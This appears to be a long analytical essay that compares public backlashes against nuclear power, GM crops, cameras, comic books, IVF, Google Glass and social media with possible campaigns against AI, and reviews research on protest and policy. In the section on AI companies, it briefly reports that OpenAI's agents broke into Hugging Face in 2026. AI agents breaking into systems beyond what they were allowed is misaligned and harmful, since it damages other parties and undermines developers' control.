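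Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue instead that the accident itself halted the growth of the American reactor fleet. Orders had already collapsed by then, so the accident cannot have caused that, though it may have prevented a recovery. Hultman and Koomey (2013) accept that fears about safety turned the public against new plants, but stress that the industry was already in economic trouble. Utilities kept finishing reactors after the accident, and the number in operation rose from 69 in 1979 to 112 in 1990, while nuclear output more than doubled.

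Nuclear policy has since varied widely between countries. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, the German government abandoned its recent decision to extend its reactors' lives by an average of 12 years and committed to closing them. *Atomkraft Nein Danke*, a study of this reversal, contrasts Germany with Britain, France and the United States, which did little beyond reviewing safety. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023.

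In the United States, the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island reopened in 1985 and ran until 2019. Physics Today's *Why did the Three Mile Island Unit 1 reactor close* lists cheap natural gas and slow growth in demand among the causes of the nuclear industry's expected decline. Two new reactors entered service in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, and demand for electricity has picked up, partly because AI data centers use so much of it. In September 2024, the Three Mile Island reactor's owner, Constellation, agreed to restart it and sell the power to Microsoft for 20 years. Microsoft was willing to buy power from the most notorious site in American nuclear history, so economics had probably done more than stigma to keep the reactor closed.

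### How Europe stopped approving GM crops

Most Europeans paid little attention to GM crops before 1996. A 1990 law already required approval before anyone could sell or plant them, and national governments voted on disputed applications. A government could temporarily ban an approved crop if it had reason to think the crop was dangerous.

In March 1996, after insisting for years that beef was safe, British ministers announced a probable link between BSE, or mad cow disease, and a fatal brain disease in people. BSE destroyed much of the public's trust in officials who vouched for food, although it had nothing to do with genetic modification. Later that year, shipments of American soybeans began to arrive with GM beans mixed in, so shoppers had no easy way to avoid them. The cloning of Dolly the sheep, which Scottish scientists announced in February 1997, gave newspapers another reason to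 write about unnatural biology. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 46% to 65% in France.

National governments acted before supermarkets did. In January 1997, the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved a GM maize that most member states had declined to support. Austria and Luxembourg banned it within a few months. Greenpeace blocked ships carrying soybeans, Friends of the Earth leafleted shoppers, and activists destroyed test plots, which made outdoor research more expensive. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. The campaign had few very large marches, but its supporters included farmers, consumer groups, religious groups, and Green parties that had entered government in several countries.

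Two British supermarket chains began selling a clearly labeled GM tomato purée in 1996. It cost less than the ordinary kind and was popular with shoppers at first. In 1998, the British frozen-food chain Iceland promised to remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products, and other large supermarkets and food manufacturers had done the same by the spring of 1999. The chains could switch to other ingredients at little cost, and none wanted to be the last one selling what newspapers called "Frankenstein food".

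In June 1999, France, Italy, Greece, Denmark and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labeling and tracing GM products. A majority required 62 of the 87 votes held by the 15 member states, so 26 votes were enough to prevent one. The five countries had 30. The Commission could legally have approved crops without a majority, as it had in 1997, but chose not to. This moratorium is called "de facto" because no law ever declared it. Writers usually date it from October 1998, the month of the last approvals before the pause.

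The EU tightened its safety assessments in 2001. In 2003 it adopted rules requiring tracing and labels for any food with an ingredient more than 0.9% GM, and in May 2004 the Commission ended the pause on approvals by allowing imports of a sweet corn. After complaints from the United States, Canada and Argentina, the World Trade Organization ruled in 2006 that the delays had broken trade rules. The ruling made little practical difference because by then few European farmers or retailers wanted the crops. Since 2015, EU governments have been able to refuse cultivation without showing that a crop is dangerous, and more than half soon did. In 2018, farmers in the EU planted roughly 100,000 hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

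Europe's rejection of GM products was only partial. Europe imports large amounts of GM soy for animal feed, and the meat from those animals needs no GM label. Europeans also accepted medicines made with genetically modified organisms, such as insulin, which had an obvious benefit. GM crops mostly benefited farmers and seed companies, so shoppers gave up little by refusing them. This lack of a consumer benefit and the beef scandal made the campaigners' task much easier, but people would not have extended their worries from beef to soybeans unless somebody had connected the two. The campaign was probably necessary for the moratorium, but it would not have been enough without five governments willing to use their votes.

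### Why the United States went the other way

In 1992, before most people had heard of GM food, the US Food and Drug Administration decided to treat it like other food, with no special label unless the product itself differed in some important way. American farmers took up GM soybeans and corn quickly from 1996, and a large share of processed food soon contained them. Shoppers who disliked the idea could not tell which products to avoid, so they put less pressure on supermarkets. Federal agencies approved crops for the whole country, so no state had a veto like Denmark's. Americans also had no scandal like BSE to turn them against their food regulators.

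American rules were stricter than European ones for several hazards between the 1960s and the mid-1980s, so a permanently relaxed American attitude to risk does not explain the difference. Opposition to GM food also continued in the United States. Vermont began requiring labels on it in July 2016, but later that month a federal law preempted the requirement with a weaker national standard that lets companies print a scannable code instead of words.

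European rules have loosened for new genomic techniques, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which can alter a plant's DNA without adding genes from an unrelated species. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that plants edited with these techniques came under the existing GM law. In December 2025, negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed to exempt edited plants from most of that law if conventional breeding could also have produced them. The seeds would need labels, but the food would not. Herbicide-tolerant plants and more heavily altered plants would remain under the GM rules. The compromise keeps most restrictions on the kinds of crops that campaigners fought in the 1990s.

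### Does AI have the same openings?

Both histories offer some encouragement to people who want to restrict AI. European campaigners against GM crops defeated a rich industry in about three years, without huge crowds. Monsanto, the American seed company that became their main target, spent $5 million on one European advertising campaign in 1998 and still lost. Kolb's finding about the strength of protest movements also suggests that a small movement can succeed. But it needs divided politicians, and anti-GM campaigners had allies in government. A movement to pause frontier AI would need the same political conditions, but many politicians who take the dangers seriously also want their own country to stay ahead in AI.

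The campaign against GM food also gave people a specific company to be angry with, Monsanto. A warning that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction does not. Campaigners against AI companions have an advantage because they can name a company and a child they say it harmed. People who worry about frontier AI could direct more anger at particular developers, but they might then lose the sympathy of safety researchers who work for those developers.

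**Trigger events.** AI could certainly have a trigger event like Three Mile Island, and the suicide cases have already been one for AI companions. Before the 1979 accident, about 60% of Americans supported building more nuclear plants and 30% opposed it. Just afterward, the public was evenly divided. The accident killed nobody at the time, and earlier American reactor accidents that did kill people had attracted much less attention. But by 1979 anti-nuclear groups had already spread doubts about the industry, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened less than two weeks before the accident. Company spokesmen then made reassuring statements that they had to withdraw. This fits the theory of social amplification, in which alarm depends on what an accident seems to reveal. The BSE scandal's effect on genetically modified crops suggests that a trigger event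 can hurt a technology that had no part in it.

But public alarm does not guarantee useful rules. After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission investigated and the government reorganized the nuclear regulator, but it still lacked technical knowledge and left some plants uninspected. The power companies arguably did more by founding an institute to inspect one another's plants. They knew that another accident anywhere would hurt them all, and most served separate regions, so they could share safety information without helping a competitor. Frontier AI developers would also suffer from one another's accidents, but they compete for the same customers, so they have more reason to keep problems secret.

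**Retailers.** The Apple and Google app stores are the nearest equivalents to the supermarkets for AI companions. If both refused companion apps, small companies would lose their easiest route to customers, though people could still use the services in a web browser. The same pressure would be much weaker against ChatGPT. A supermarket could replace GM soy with ordinary soy and few customers would notice, but an app store has no similar substitute for a chatbot that millions of people use. Frontier developers also sell directly to businesses, and retailers have no part in training models.

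The data centers that run chatbots usually need planning permission, and some communities have already voted to restrict them. Local opponents can therefore delay data centers, as they did reactors. Delay would hurt AI developers less than it hurt electric utilities, because a data center takes less time to build than most reactors did and a company can often choose another site, while a utility had to serve its own region. Local officials also mostly deal with water, noise and electricity supply, so they could stop every data center in a county without causing anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities.

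The comparison with AI is weakest on vetoes. European law banned GM crops unless they were approved, so five governments could keep them out by refusing to agree. In both the United States and the EU, a developer can generally release a frontier AI model without a government vote, so the model goes on sale even when politicians disagree. The many opportunities for obstruction that helped opponents of nuclear power in the United States can now help AI companies block a bill.

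Italy's data protection authority used an existing privacy law to force ChatGPT offline temporarily in 2023, and courts can order a company to change a product. But neither has a general duty to approve frontier models before release. A law creating such a duty would make developers responsible for winning approval, as Europe's GM rules did with seed companies. Europe adopted its approval rule in 1990, when hardly anyone was paying attention and the industry had almost nothing on sale. Legislators who want a similar rule for frontier AI would have to pass it against companies that already have millions of customers.

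## How cameras, comics, IVF, Google Glass and social media fared

Opponents of nuclear power and GM crops could fight at licensing hearings and approval votes. The makers of cameras, comic books and social media needed no permission to sell, so their critics had to find other ways to restrain them. These products also resemble AI companions more than nuclear reactors do, because people objected to their effects on privacy, children and personal relationships. People raised similar objections to in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb, and to Google Glass, a small computer and camera worn like glasses.

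| Technology | Complaint | Who pressed it | Trigger event | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable cameras | Strangers could take and sell anyone's picture | Newspapers, without a lasting organization | A court ruling in 1902 | A narrow privacy law and general acceptance | 15 years from the first Kodak |
| Comic books | Crime and horror stories corrupted children | Teachers, churches, civic groups, psychiatrists | No single event | An industry code and some state laws | About 20 years from the first comic books |
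| IVF | It was unnatural, unsafe and destroyed embryos | Religious and anti-abortion groups | The first birth, which helped supporters | Acceptance, with limits on public money | Majority approval within days of the first birth |
| Google Glass | Wearers could film people secretly | Bar owners and privacy campaigners | No single event | Stigma and withdrawal | Under two years from the first sales |
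| Social media | It harmed children's mental health and safety | Parents, psychologists, politicians | A leak of company research in 2021 | Age limits and jury verdicts, with continued mass use | About 20 years from Facebook's launch |

### Portable cameras

Photography took skill and equipment until 1888, when George Eastman began selling the Kodak. Customers pressed a button, mailed the camera to the factory and got back their prints and a fresh roll of film. By 1905 the company had sold 1.2 million cameras and nearly a third of Americans had taken up photography, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Rise of the Camera Launched a Fight*. Newspapers warned readers to "beware the Kodak", and people called keen photographers "Kodak fiends". But newspapers also paid twice as much for a picture of a famous person taken unawares as for a studio portrait.

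Advertisers prompted a law by using people's portraits without their consent. Commercial modeling did not exist yet and respectable people did not want to appear in advertisements, so companies bought portraits from photographers without telling the sitters. A flour company printed about 25,000 posters of a New York teenager, Abigail Roberson, under the words "Flour of the Family". Friends recognized her, strangers jeered, and she took to her bed with shock. She sued for $15,000 and a court order to stop the use of the posters.

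New York's highest court rejected her claim in June 1902. In *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co*, Chief Judge Parker (1902) wrote for the court that the portrait was a good one and therefore not libelous, and that no precedent established a right of privacy. If the court invented such a right, he argued, it could not limit the right to pictures. People would sue over unwelcome remarks about their looks or habits, and the courts would fill with absurd cases. But he added that the legislature could forbid anyone to use a person's picture in advertising without consent.

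After an outcry in the newspapers, the legislature did so in its next session, in 1903. This fits Kingdon's theory of policy windows well, because lawyers had been discussing a right of privacy since an article in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1890, and Parker's opinion practically contained the bill. Georgia's supreme court recognized a similar right soon afterward, and courts in nearly every other state eventually followed.

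The New York law required businesses to get written consent before using someone's likeness for advertising or trade. It didn't stop amateurs from photographing strangers, the subject of most of the warnings, so it didn't hurt Kodak. Parker encountered this gap in 1904, when he was seeking the presidency and complained to reporters about photographers following him. Roberson replied publicly that, under his own ruling in her case, he had no right to be left alone.

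### Comic books

By 1954, American publishers were selling about 1.2 billion comic books a year, according to *The Senate Comic Book Hearings of 1954* (Hastings, 2022). More than 90% of children read them. Teachers had been complaining since the 1930s. Nyberg, a historian of comics censorship, explains that teachers thought comics spoiled children's reading, and that children were choosing their own reading for the first time. Church and civic groups objected to scantily clad women and glamorous criminals. After the Second World War, rising alarm about juvenile delinquency led psychiatrists to join the critics. *The Eye Is the Window for the Soul*, a dissertation on the movement, likewise stresses that parents, teachers, ministers and politicians felt they were losing authority.

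The best-known critic of comics was the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham, who wanted to ban their sale to children. His book *Seduction of the Innocent* came out in the spring of 1954, as a Senate subcommittee on delinquency held hearings in New York. Most other experts disagreed with him that comics were an important cause of crime. At the hearings, senators asked William Gaines, a publisher of horror comics, whether a cover showing a woman's severed head was in good taste. Gaines said it was, for a horror comic, and his answer made the front page of the *New York Times*.

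According to History Matters' *Code of the Comics Magazine Association of America, Inc*, the subcommittee warned publishers that if they failed to regulate themselves, the government would find "other ways and means" to protect children. The threat was partly a bluff, because the Supreme Court had overturned a state ban on crime literature in 1948, and the subcommittee's own report, in March 1955, rejected government censorship. By then the publishers had already given in. On October 26, 1954, less than five months after the last hearing, their new trade association adopted a code that banned vampires, werewolves and torture and forbade disrespect toward police officers or judges. By the end of December, the code's administrator had ordered changes to 5,656 drawings.

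The code was officially voluntary, but nearly all wholesalers refused comics without the association's seal, so a publisher who ignored the code could hardly reach the newsstands. Gaines held out briefly, then joined. He quarreled with the administrator and left comics in 1955 to turn *Mad* into a magazine, a format the code did not cover. Several other publishers closed. Nyberg blames the code only in part, since comics were also losing readers to television.

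Some states also passed laws. Connecticut prohibited the sale of crime and horror comics to anyone under 18, and California stopped distributors from forcing newsdealers to take horror comics to get other magazines. The code outlasted the alarm by decades. It weakened only when specialist comic shops got their own distributors, who did not insist on the seal. The last two publishers to use the seal dropped it in 2011.

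The case against comics was partly fabricated. Wertham's papers became widely available to researchers in 2010, and Carol Tilley, who teaches library science, compared his case notes with his book. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!* reports that she found Wertham had changed children's ages, rearranged their words and made one 15-year-old boy's remarks appear to come from five boys. He also blamed comics for the truancy of a girl he had never met, without mentioning that she belonged to a gang and had a reading disability. Nyberg defends Wertham as a serious social psychiatrist who used anecdotes because they moved the public. Publishers had been subject to the code for more than half a century before anyone checked his evidence.

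### In vitro fertilization

In 1969, before the first IVF birth, a Harris poll found that most Americans thought producing "test-tube babies" was "against God's will", according to Reason's *Americans Afraid of Genome-Editing to Cure Sick Kids*. Doctors also worried that handling the embryo might cause birth defects.

Louise Brown was born healthy in England on July 25, 1978. Less than two weeks later, Gallup interviewed 2,684 American adults. Kiefer (2003), in *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization*, reports that 93% had heard of the birth, 60% favored IVF, 28% opposed it, and 53% said they would use it themselves if they could not otherwise have a child.

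Commentators often say these polls show a turnaround and expect the same for other technologies that people find unnatural. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* objects that the public was fascinated and approving from the start. The polls cannot settle the matter because Harris and Gallup asked different questions. Harris asked about God's will, while Gallup asked whether people opposed IVF because it was "not natural" or favored it because it would help childless couples. The same person could easily have agreed with the majority both times.

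Approval of IVF in 1978 was also more cautious than Gallup's figures suggest. An ethics board at the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare reviewed a Harris survey of 1,501 women from August of that year. In it, 85% said IVF should be an option for couples who could not otherwise have children. But 63% wanted to prohibit it as standard practice until research had shown whether it raised the risk of birth defects, and only 24% wanted it available immediately.

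The birth was a trigger event that helped the technology, because it gave the press a baby and two delighted parents to write about. *‘Now She’s Just an Ordinary Baby’*, a study of the British coverage, points out that newspapers could have focused on the techniques and their possible uses, which might have made the story much less cheerful.

Opponents of IVF did organize. HEW's board held 11 public hearings between September and December 1978 and heard 179 witnesses, many of them from Catholic and right-to-life groups. The most common objection to federal funding was that researchers would create and destroy human embryos. The board still judged such research acceptable in principle in 1979. The government then let the board lapse, but its rules still required the board's approval for any IVF research grant, so no federal money was available until Congress removed the requirement in 1993.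 Private clinics needed no grant and kept expanding, so the lack of federal funding that opponents had sought did not stop the spread of IVF.

By 2003, more than a million IVF babies had been born, and the fear that the procedure would produce damaged children had largely gone. In Australia, support for IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001, according to *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*. Healthy births could not settle the moral objection to destroying embryos, which lasted much longer. Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* found in 2024 that 82% of Americans considered IVF morally acceptable, but they split 49% to 43% on whether it was moral to destroy leftover frozen embryos.

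### Google Glass

In March 2013, before anyone could buy Google Glass, a Seattle bar called the 5 Point announced that it would not admit people wearing it. The Washington Times (2013) reported that the owner told a radio station the ban was partly a joke to get a reaction on Facebook, but also that his customers did not want to be secretly filmed. Selected testers got the device that April for $1,500.

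Restaurants, casinos, hospitals and schools soon banned Google Glass too. A group called Stop The Cyborgs supplied cafés with "Glass Ban" signs but said it did not want a complete government ban, according to SCL's *Google Glass*, an article from a British society for technology lawyers. A privacy campaigner at the American group Consumer Watchdog called the device "a perfect stalker's tool". In May 2013, members of Congress from both parties sent Google questions about privacy. In June, Google announced that it would not allow facial recognition apps, a concession that Mondaq's *Narrow Vision* attributes to the congressional inquiry.

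People also began calling wearers "Glassholes". When Google opened sales to the general public in May 2014, KGO's *Backlash grows over people wearing Google Glass* (2014) described resentment as still growing. Google stopped selling the first edition in January 2015 (Newcomb, 2015, *From 'Glassholes' to Privacy Issues*), though no legislature had prohibited it.

Google Glass is the clearest case of stigma among the five. People who disliked the device were in the same room as the person enjoying it, and everyone could see who was wearing one. A bar owner could act the same day, without evidence of harm or majority support. It is harder to say how much the stigma contributed to its withdrawal. Glass was expensive and most people had no obvious use for it, so it might well have failed without the stigma.

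The rejection of Google Glass did not extend to smart glasses in general, or at least it did not last. In 2025, EssilorLuxottica, which owns Ray-Ban, sold more than seven million pairs of the AI glasses it makes with Meta. They cost a few hundred dollars and look like ordinary glasses. Their ordinary look should strengthen the original complaint about secret filming, because people are less likely to notice the camera, but it also makes the wearer much harder to shame. The always-listening Friend pendant invites a similar complaint.

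### Social media

Alarm about social media took far longer to lead to laws. Facebook started in 2004, and by the late 2010s some psychologists were blaming social media and smartphones for rising depression among teenagers, parents were organizing pledges to delay buying phones, and politicians were denouncing the companies. Matt Hancock, then the British health secretary, promoted screen-time limits for teenagers and talked regularly about standing up to the companies. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, Orben (2020) judged that he had achieved relatively little beyond good headlines.

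A stronger trigger event came in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released internal documents. They included company research in which some teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies. Critics could now go beyond outside studies and accuse the company of knowing about a problem and keeping quiet.

Australia passed a law in 2024 that requires large platforms to keep children under 16 from having accounts. It took effect on December 10, 2025, and imposes heavy fines on companies but no penalties on children or parents. Britain began enforcing child-safety duties on platforms in July 2025. American states passed laws on age checks and parental consent, although judges blocked several on free-speech grounds. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety, and a Los Angeles jury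 awarded $6 million to a young woman who blamed Instagram and YouTube for harming her mental health. Legislators now cite social media as a reason to regulate AI companions sooner.

By the time these rules arrived, social media had billions of users. A platform that must exclude children generally has to check adults as well, which raises privacy problems for far more people than an age limit would have in 2006. Orben makes the same point about a British plan for age checks on pornography sites, which would have required databases of extremely sensitive information. Collingridge described this problem of timing. Adults have meanwhile gone on using social media much as before, so it has been regulated and accepted at the same time.

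### What makes an alarm a panic

The sociologist Stanley Cohen popularized the term "moral panic" in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), about the British reaction to fights between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. In Cohen's account, news media exaggerate a fairly minor event. Politicians, editors and religious leaders then condemn the people involved, whom Cohen called "folk devils", as a threat to society's values, and experts offer diagnoses and remedies. The alarm fades, but new laws, policing or stigma may remain.

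Comic books fit this sequence closely, except that the initial event was missing. Cameras fit it poorly, because nobody exaggerated Roberson's complaint. The company had in fact printed 25,000 posters of her.

Orben proposed a "Sisyphean cycle" to explain why such alarms recur with new technologies. It is named after the man in Greek myth who must forever roll the same boulder uphill, and it has four stages. First, people worry about a technology that is taking up more of children's time and connect it to a trend that already troubles them. Politicians then take up the worry, which wins them attention with little effort, but leave scientists to find the answers. The scientists lack a general theory of how media affect people, so they start again from basic questions such as whether the technology is addictive. Before they finish, a newer technology takes over the public's attention.

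In 1941 the pediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film, and compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. Many parents today would be happy for their child to listen to a radio play. Orben argues that researchers repeat themselves too: they begin by asking what a whole technology does to all children, gradually learn that it depends on the child and the content, and then forget this when the next technology arrives. Researchers who ask whether chatbots make people lonely, without distinguishing between kinds of chatbots or people, would be starting this cycle again.

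Social media has departed from the last stage of the cycle. People kept worrying about it after AI chatbots arrived and caused widespread alarm, and its critics won their biggest legal victories after that. The cycle also doesn't show that the fears were wrong. Orben mainly criticizes how slowly science and government deal with them, and by the end of the article is fairly sympathetic to early action, for the reason Collingridge gave. More recently, Orben and a colleague argued in *Science* that research on digital harms moves too slowly for governments to hold companies to account, as the University of Cambridge reported.

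Several kinds of evidence can help distinguish a panic from a justified alarm:

- **Original records.** Wertham's argument would have suffered badly if a skeptical colleague had read his case notes in 1954. Haugen's documents came from the company itself, which made them harder to dismiss. In the lawsuits over AI companions, the equivalent records are the chat logs.
- **Exposure.** If companions cause suicidal behavior, it should be more common among heavy users than among equally lonely people who do not use them, and it should decline after a company makes its product safer. A rise in both chatbot use and teenage distress would show much less.
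- **Response to good news.** Worry about birth defects from IVF shrank as healthy children accumulated. In a panic, reassuring evidence makes little difference, as happened with television in the 1960s and afterward.

A product may also seriously harm a few people while coverage gives a false impression of the risk to everyone else. The evidence on AI companions so far is compatible with that.

These tests are less useful for frontier AI because nobody can compare rates of a catastrophe that has not happened. The best available substitutes are evaluations of what models can do, records of near misses, and the views of people who understand the systems and have nothing to gain from raising alarm.

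### Are AI companies feeding the panic?

In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (November 2026), Luccioni and LaCroix argue that AI companies are stirring up a moral panic about AI. They think this panic departs from Cohen's pattern in two ways. The loudest warnings come from executives, scientists and investors at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, rather than from the outside moralists Cohen would have expected. The folk devil, usually a group of people with little power, is here an imaginary, all-powerful machine.

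Luccioni and LaCroix argue that companies benefit from this in several ways. A warning that a product could destroy civilization also advertises its power, which attracts investors. Fear of future disasters draws attention away from pollution, lost jobs and copyright. It also supports demands for licensing and expensive compliance, which a large developer can afford more easily than a small competitor. Finally, talk of machines acting on their own obscures who is responsible. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, people discussed "rogue" agents when, in Luccioni and LaCroix's view, they should have discussed a company's security failure.

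The vagueness of the word "AI" makes all this easier. Luccioni and LaCroix describe protests where some posters show killer robots and others give figures for the water chatbots use. They argue that protesters who treat AI as one menacing thing end up confirming the companies' own story about it. They would prefer laws on particular uses, with ordinary consumer, negligence and copyright law covering the rest. They also believe people often exaggerate the dangers of AI companions, but they cite the wrongful-death suits against OpenAI as a sensible use of existing law.

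The argument explains why an executive might exaggerate, but a motive to exaggerate does not make a warning false. Oil companies would also have profited from exaggerating how useful oil was, yet it was very useful. Luccioni and LaCroix acknowledge that some of the field's most respected researchers have warned of an existential threat, and many of them have no AI product to sell. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI can be responsible for poor security, but its agents' conduct is also evidence that developers have trouble controlling such systems.

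Companies' positions on proposed laws can test the theory that the warnings are mainly marketing. If the theory is right, companies should support rules that burden small competitors and resist rules that would delay their own models or make them pay for present harms. Support for a rule that hurts them without giving them an advantage over small competitors would count against the theory.

Luccioni and LaCroix may also have identified a reason to expect spillover. A person angry about a chatbot and a person afraid of superintelligence can join the same anti-AI movement. That would make the movement larger, but it would also make it harder for a legislator to work out what its members want, and easier to satisfy them with a measure that addresses only one of the two concerns.

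### Law, self-regulation, stigma or acceptance

Legislators passed laws fairly easily in these cases when they could protect an identifiable group without taking the product away from most of its users. New York stopped advertisers from exploiting people's portraits but left amateur photographers alone. Australia set a minimum age for social media but let adults keep their accounts. Laws on AI companions for minors also protect one group while leaving most users' access alone, whereas a pause in frontier AI would deny everyone the next model.

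Comic-book publishers adopted a code because they feared a law that Congress was reluctant to pass, and wholesalers enforced it by refusing comics that broke it. Frontier developers have also published safety policies under the threat of regulation, but no comparable middleman refuses their models if the developers break those policies. The firms that rent out computing power could conceivably do so, though some invest in the developers or build frontier models themselves. For companion apps, the app stores could fill the wholesalers' role.

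Stigma was strongest where use was visible and harmed bystanders. Most conversations with AI companions happen on ordinary phones, so outsiders have little opportunity to disapprove unless the user tells them. A backlash like the one against Google Glass is therefore more likely for wearable companions than for apps. People accepted IVF most quickly. It offered something they badly wanted and soon produced healthy children. For similar acceptance, companion companies would need equally convincing evidence that their products relieve loneliness.

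These five cases are easy to find because people remember the court case, Senate hearing or insult associated with them. Talakoob (2026), in *Generative AI as Support, Not Replacement, in Human-Centered Design*, recalls a much less famous backlash. In 1889 the *New York Times* reported a "War on Telephone Poles", in which property owners sawed the poles down or guarded their sidewalks with rifles. The telephone companies won so completely that hardly anyone now thinks of the telephone as controversial. Complaints that died within a month, and products that their makers abandoned at the first sign of hostility, left even less of a trace. Famous cases therefore probably overstate how often a backlash has dramatic consequences, and researchers can't use them to estimate the odds that the next one will succeed. To estimate those odds, they have to list campaigns without regard to how they ended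 and then count the results.

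## What comparisons of many campaigns show about protest and policy

Political scientists have drawn up such lists, but more often of policies than of campaigns. They take proposals from opinion polls and check whether governments did what most people wanted. A smaller group of researchers counts protests and looks for later changes in policy or opinion. Their results are less encouraging for campaigners than the famous cases are.

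### How often policy follows opinion

*The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003), by the sociologist Paul Burstein, reviewed research published in major journals. Researchers found that opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of their tests. The effect was stronger on salient issues, and it remained when researchers accounted for parties and interest groups. But Burstein argued in a 2006 article that such estimates are too high, because researchers mostly study issues that people already care about. Journals also tend to prefer positive results.

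Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips used a stricter test in *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012). They estimated support for 39 policies in each American state and compared it with the law there. States where a policy was more popular were much more likely to have it, but the law matched majority opinion only about half the time.

Public opinion can predict which states pass a law even when many states go against their own majorities. Suppose every state where more than 65% of people want a law passes it, and no other state does. Opinion then predicts the law perfectly, but every state with support between 50% and 65% goes against its majority. Lax and Phillips found that policy was more likely to match majority opinion on salient issues, so legislators would have little reason to pass a frontier safety measure that 55% of voters mildly favor.

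Policy that matches majority opinion half the time does no better than a coin toss. Matsusaka's *Popular Control of Public Policy* found a slightly higher rate, 59%, for ten prominent issues across the 50 states. Matsusaka (2025) found that individual legislators voted with the majority 66% of the time. Some popular proposals presumably never reach a vote, which would help explain why legislators' votes match majority opinion more often than the laws do.

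Each of these figures covers a single point in time, and policy may catch up later. O'Connell's *Dynamic Responsiveness in the American States, 1936 to 2014* summarizes research that followed the states for almost eight decades and found that changes in public opinion were associated with changes in policy. States with direct democracy or term limits were not consistently more responsive.

### Whose opinion counts

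In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes in national policy, asked between 1981 and 2002, and recorded whether the government made each change within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among Americans with middle incomes and among those richer than 90% of the population, and recorded which side interest groups took.

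The preferences of affluent citizens, interest groups and average citizens each predicted what the government did when considered alone. Gilens and Page then put all three into one model to estimate the strength of each one's effect with the other two held constant. The coefficients were 0.76 for the affluent, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for average citizens. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens had little or no independent influence, and newspapers called the United States an oligarchy.

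Bashir (2015) objected that rich and average Americans mostly want the same things, so it is hard for Gilens and Page's model to separate their influence. Even after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error, the correlation between the two groups' preferences was 0.78. Bashir tested Gilens and Page's method on artificial data with known coefficients. When the true coefficient for average citizens was about 0.4, the method estimated it at essentially zero in more than 20% of trials.

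The criticism weakens Gilens and Page's result but doesn't overturn it. By Bashir's calculation, a true value of 0.41 was about 40% as likely as 0.03 to produce the published numbers. Someone who initially considered the two values equally likely should therefore give 0.03, the value that favors Gilens and Page, a probability of about 71% (1 ÷ 1.4), which is well short of proof.

Bashir also counted 185 cases in which the two income groups were on opposite sides, and average citizens got their way in 47% of them. This is partly because they more often wanted no change, which is the usual result. The full model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. It also had fewer independent tests than it seemed to, because at least nine of the questions were about one trade agreement, NAFTA.

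In *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, a reply to another critic, Gilens (2015) defended the distinction between getting a policy and causing it. Ordinary people often get what they want because richer people want it too, and Gilens did not think that was enough for democracy. For AI, the dispute matters mainly if affluent and average citizens want different rules. The tendency for policy to stay the same matters either way, because supporters of frontier safety measures need a new law, while developers only need to prevent one.

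### What protest adds

Most research on protest covers one movement at a time. In *Social Protest and Policy Change* (2004), the political scientist Marco Giugni compared environmental, antinuclear and peace movements in the United States, Italy and Switzerland. Giugni counted the protests that one major newspaper in each country reported and tested whether policy changed along with the number of protests over time.

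Giugni (2007) concluded in *Useless Protest?* that the movements had little if any effect on policy in the United States from 1977 to 1995. To affect policy, they seemed to need protest, allies in government and favorable public opinion at the same time. Kolb likewise found that the strength of antinuclear movements made no significant difference by itself.

*The Policy Impact of Social Movements*, by Giugni and Yamasaki, reanalyzed the data from all three countries with a technique designed to test combinations of causes. Nineteen years is a short period for such a test, because a few unusual years can make one combination look decisive. The analysis also misses any protests that newspapers did not report.

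Protest may still work indirectly by changing what the public thinks. Gethin and Pons (2024), in *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, tested this in 14 American protest movements between 2017 and 2022. They checked whether attitudes shifted when each movement began, and whether the shift was greater in places with larger protests. The protests produced much online activity, but only those after the police killing of George Floyd measurably changed opinions or votes. Estimates for the other movements were close to zero and precise enough to rule out large effects. A later version of the paper, *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, extends the analysis to what legislators do.

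Other evidence is more favorable to protest. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) studied the rallies that the conservative Tea Party movement held across the United States on April 15, 2009. They compared places where it rained with places that stayed dry, since rain kept people at home for reasons unrelated to their politics. Rallies were larger in the dry places, and Republicans did better there in the 2010 elections. The Tea Party had a major political party ready to make use of the movement, which is close to the combination Giugni described, but campaigners for frontier safety measures have no such party behind them.

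### What happens after a company gives in

Companies often make concessions in the hope of ending protests. American nuclear power provides a test of whether this works, because utilities completed only about half of the reactors regulators licensed. *Firm Behavior and the Evolution of Activism* (Piazza and Perretti, 2019) compared what happened in local communities after utilities canceled reactors and after they finished them. The data included 341 antinuclear protests that the *New York Times* reported between 1960 and 1995.

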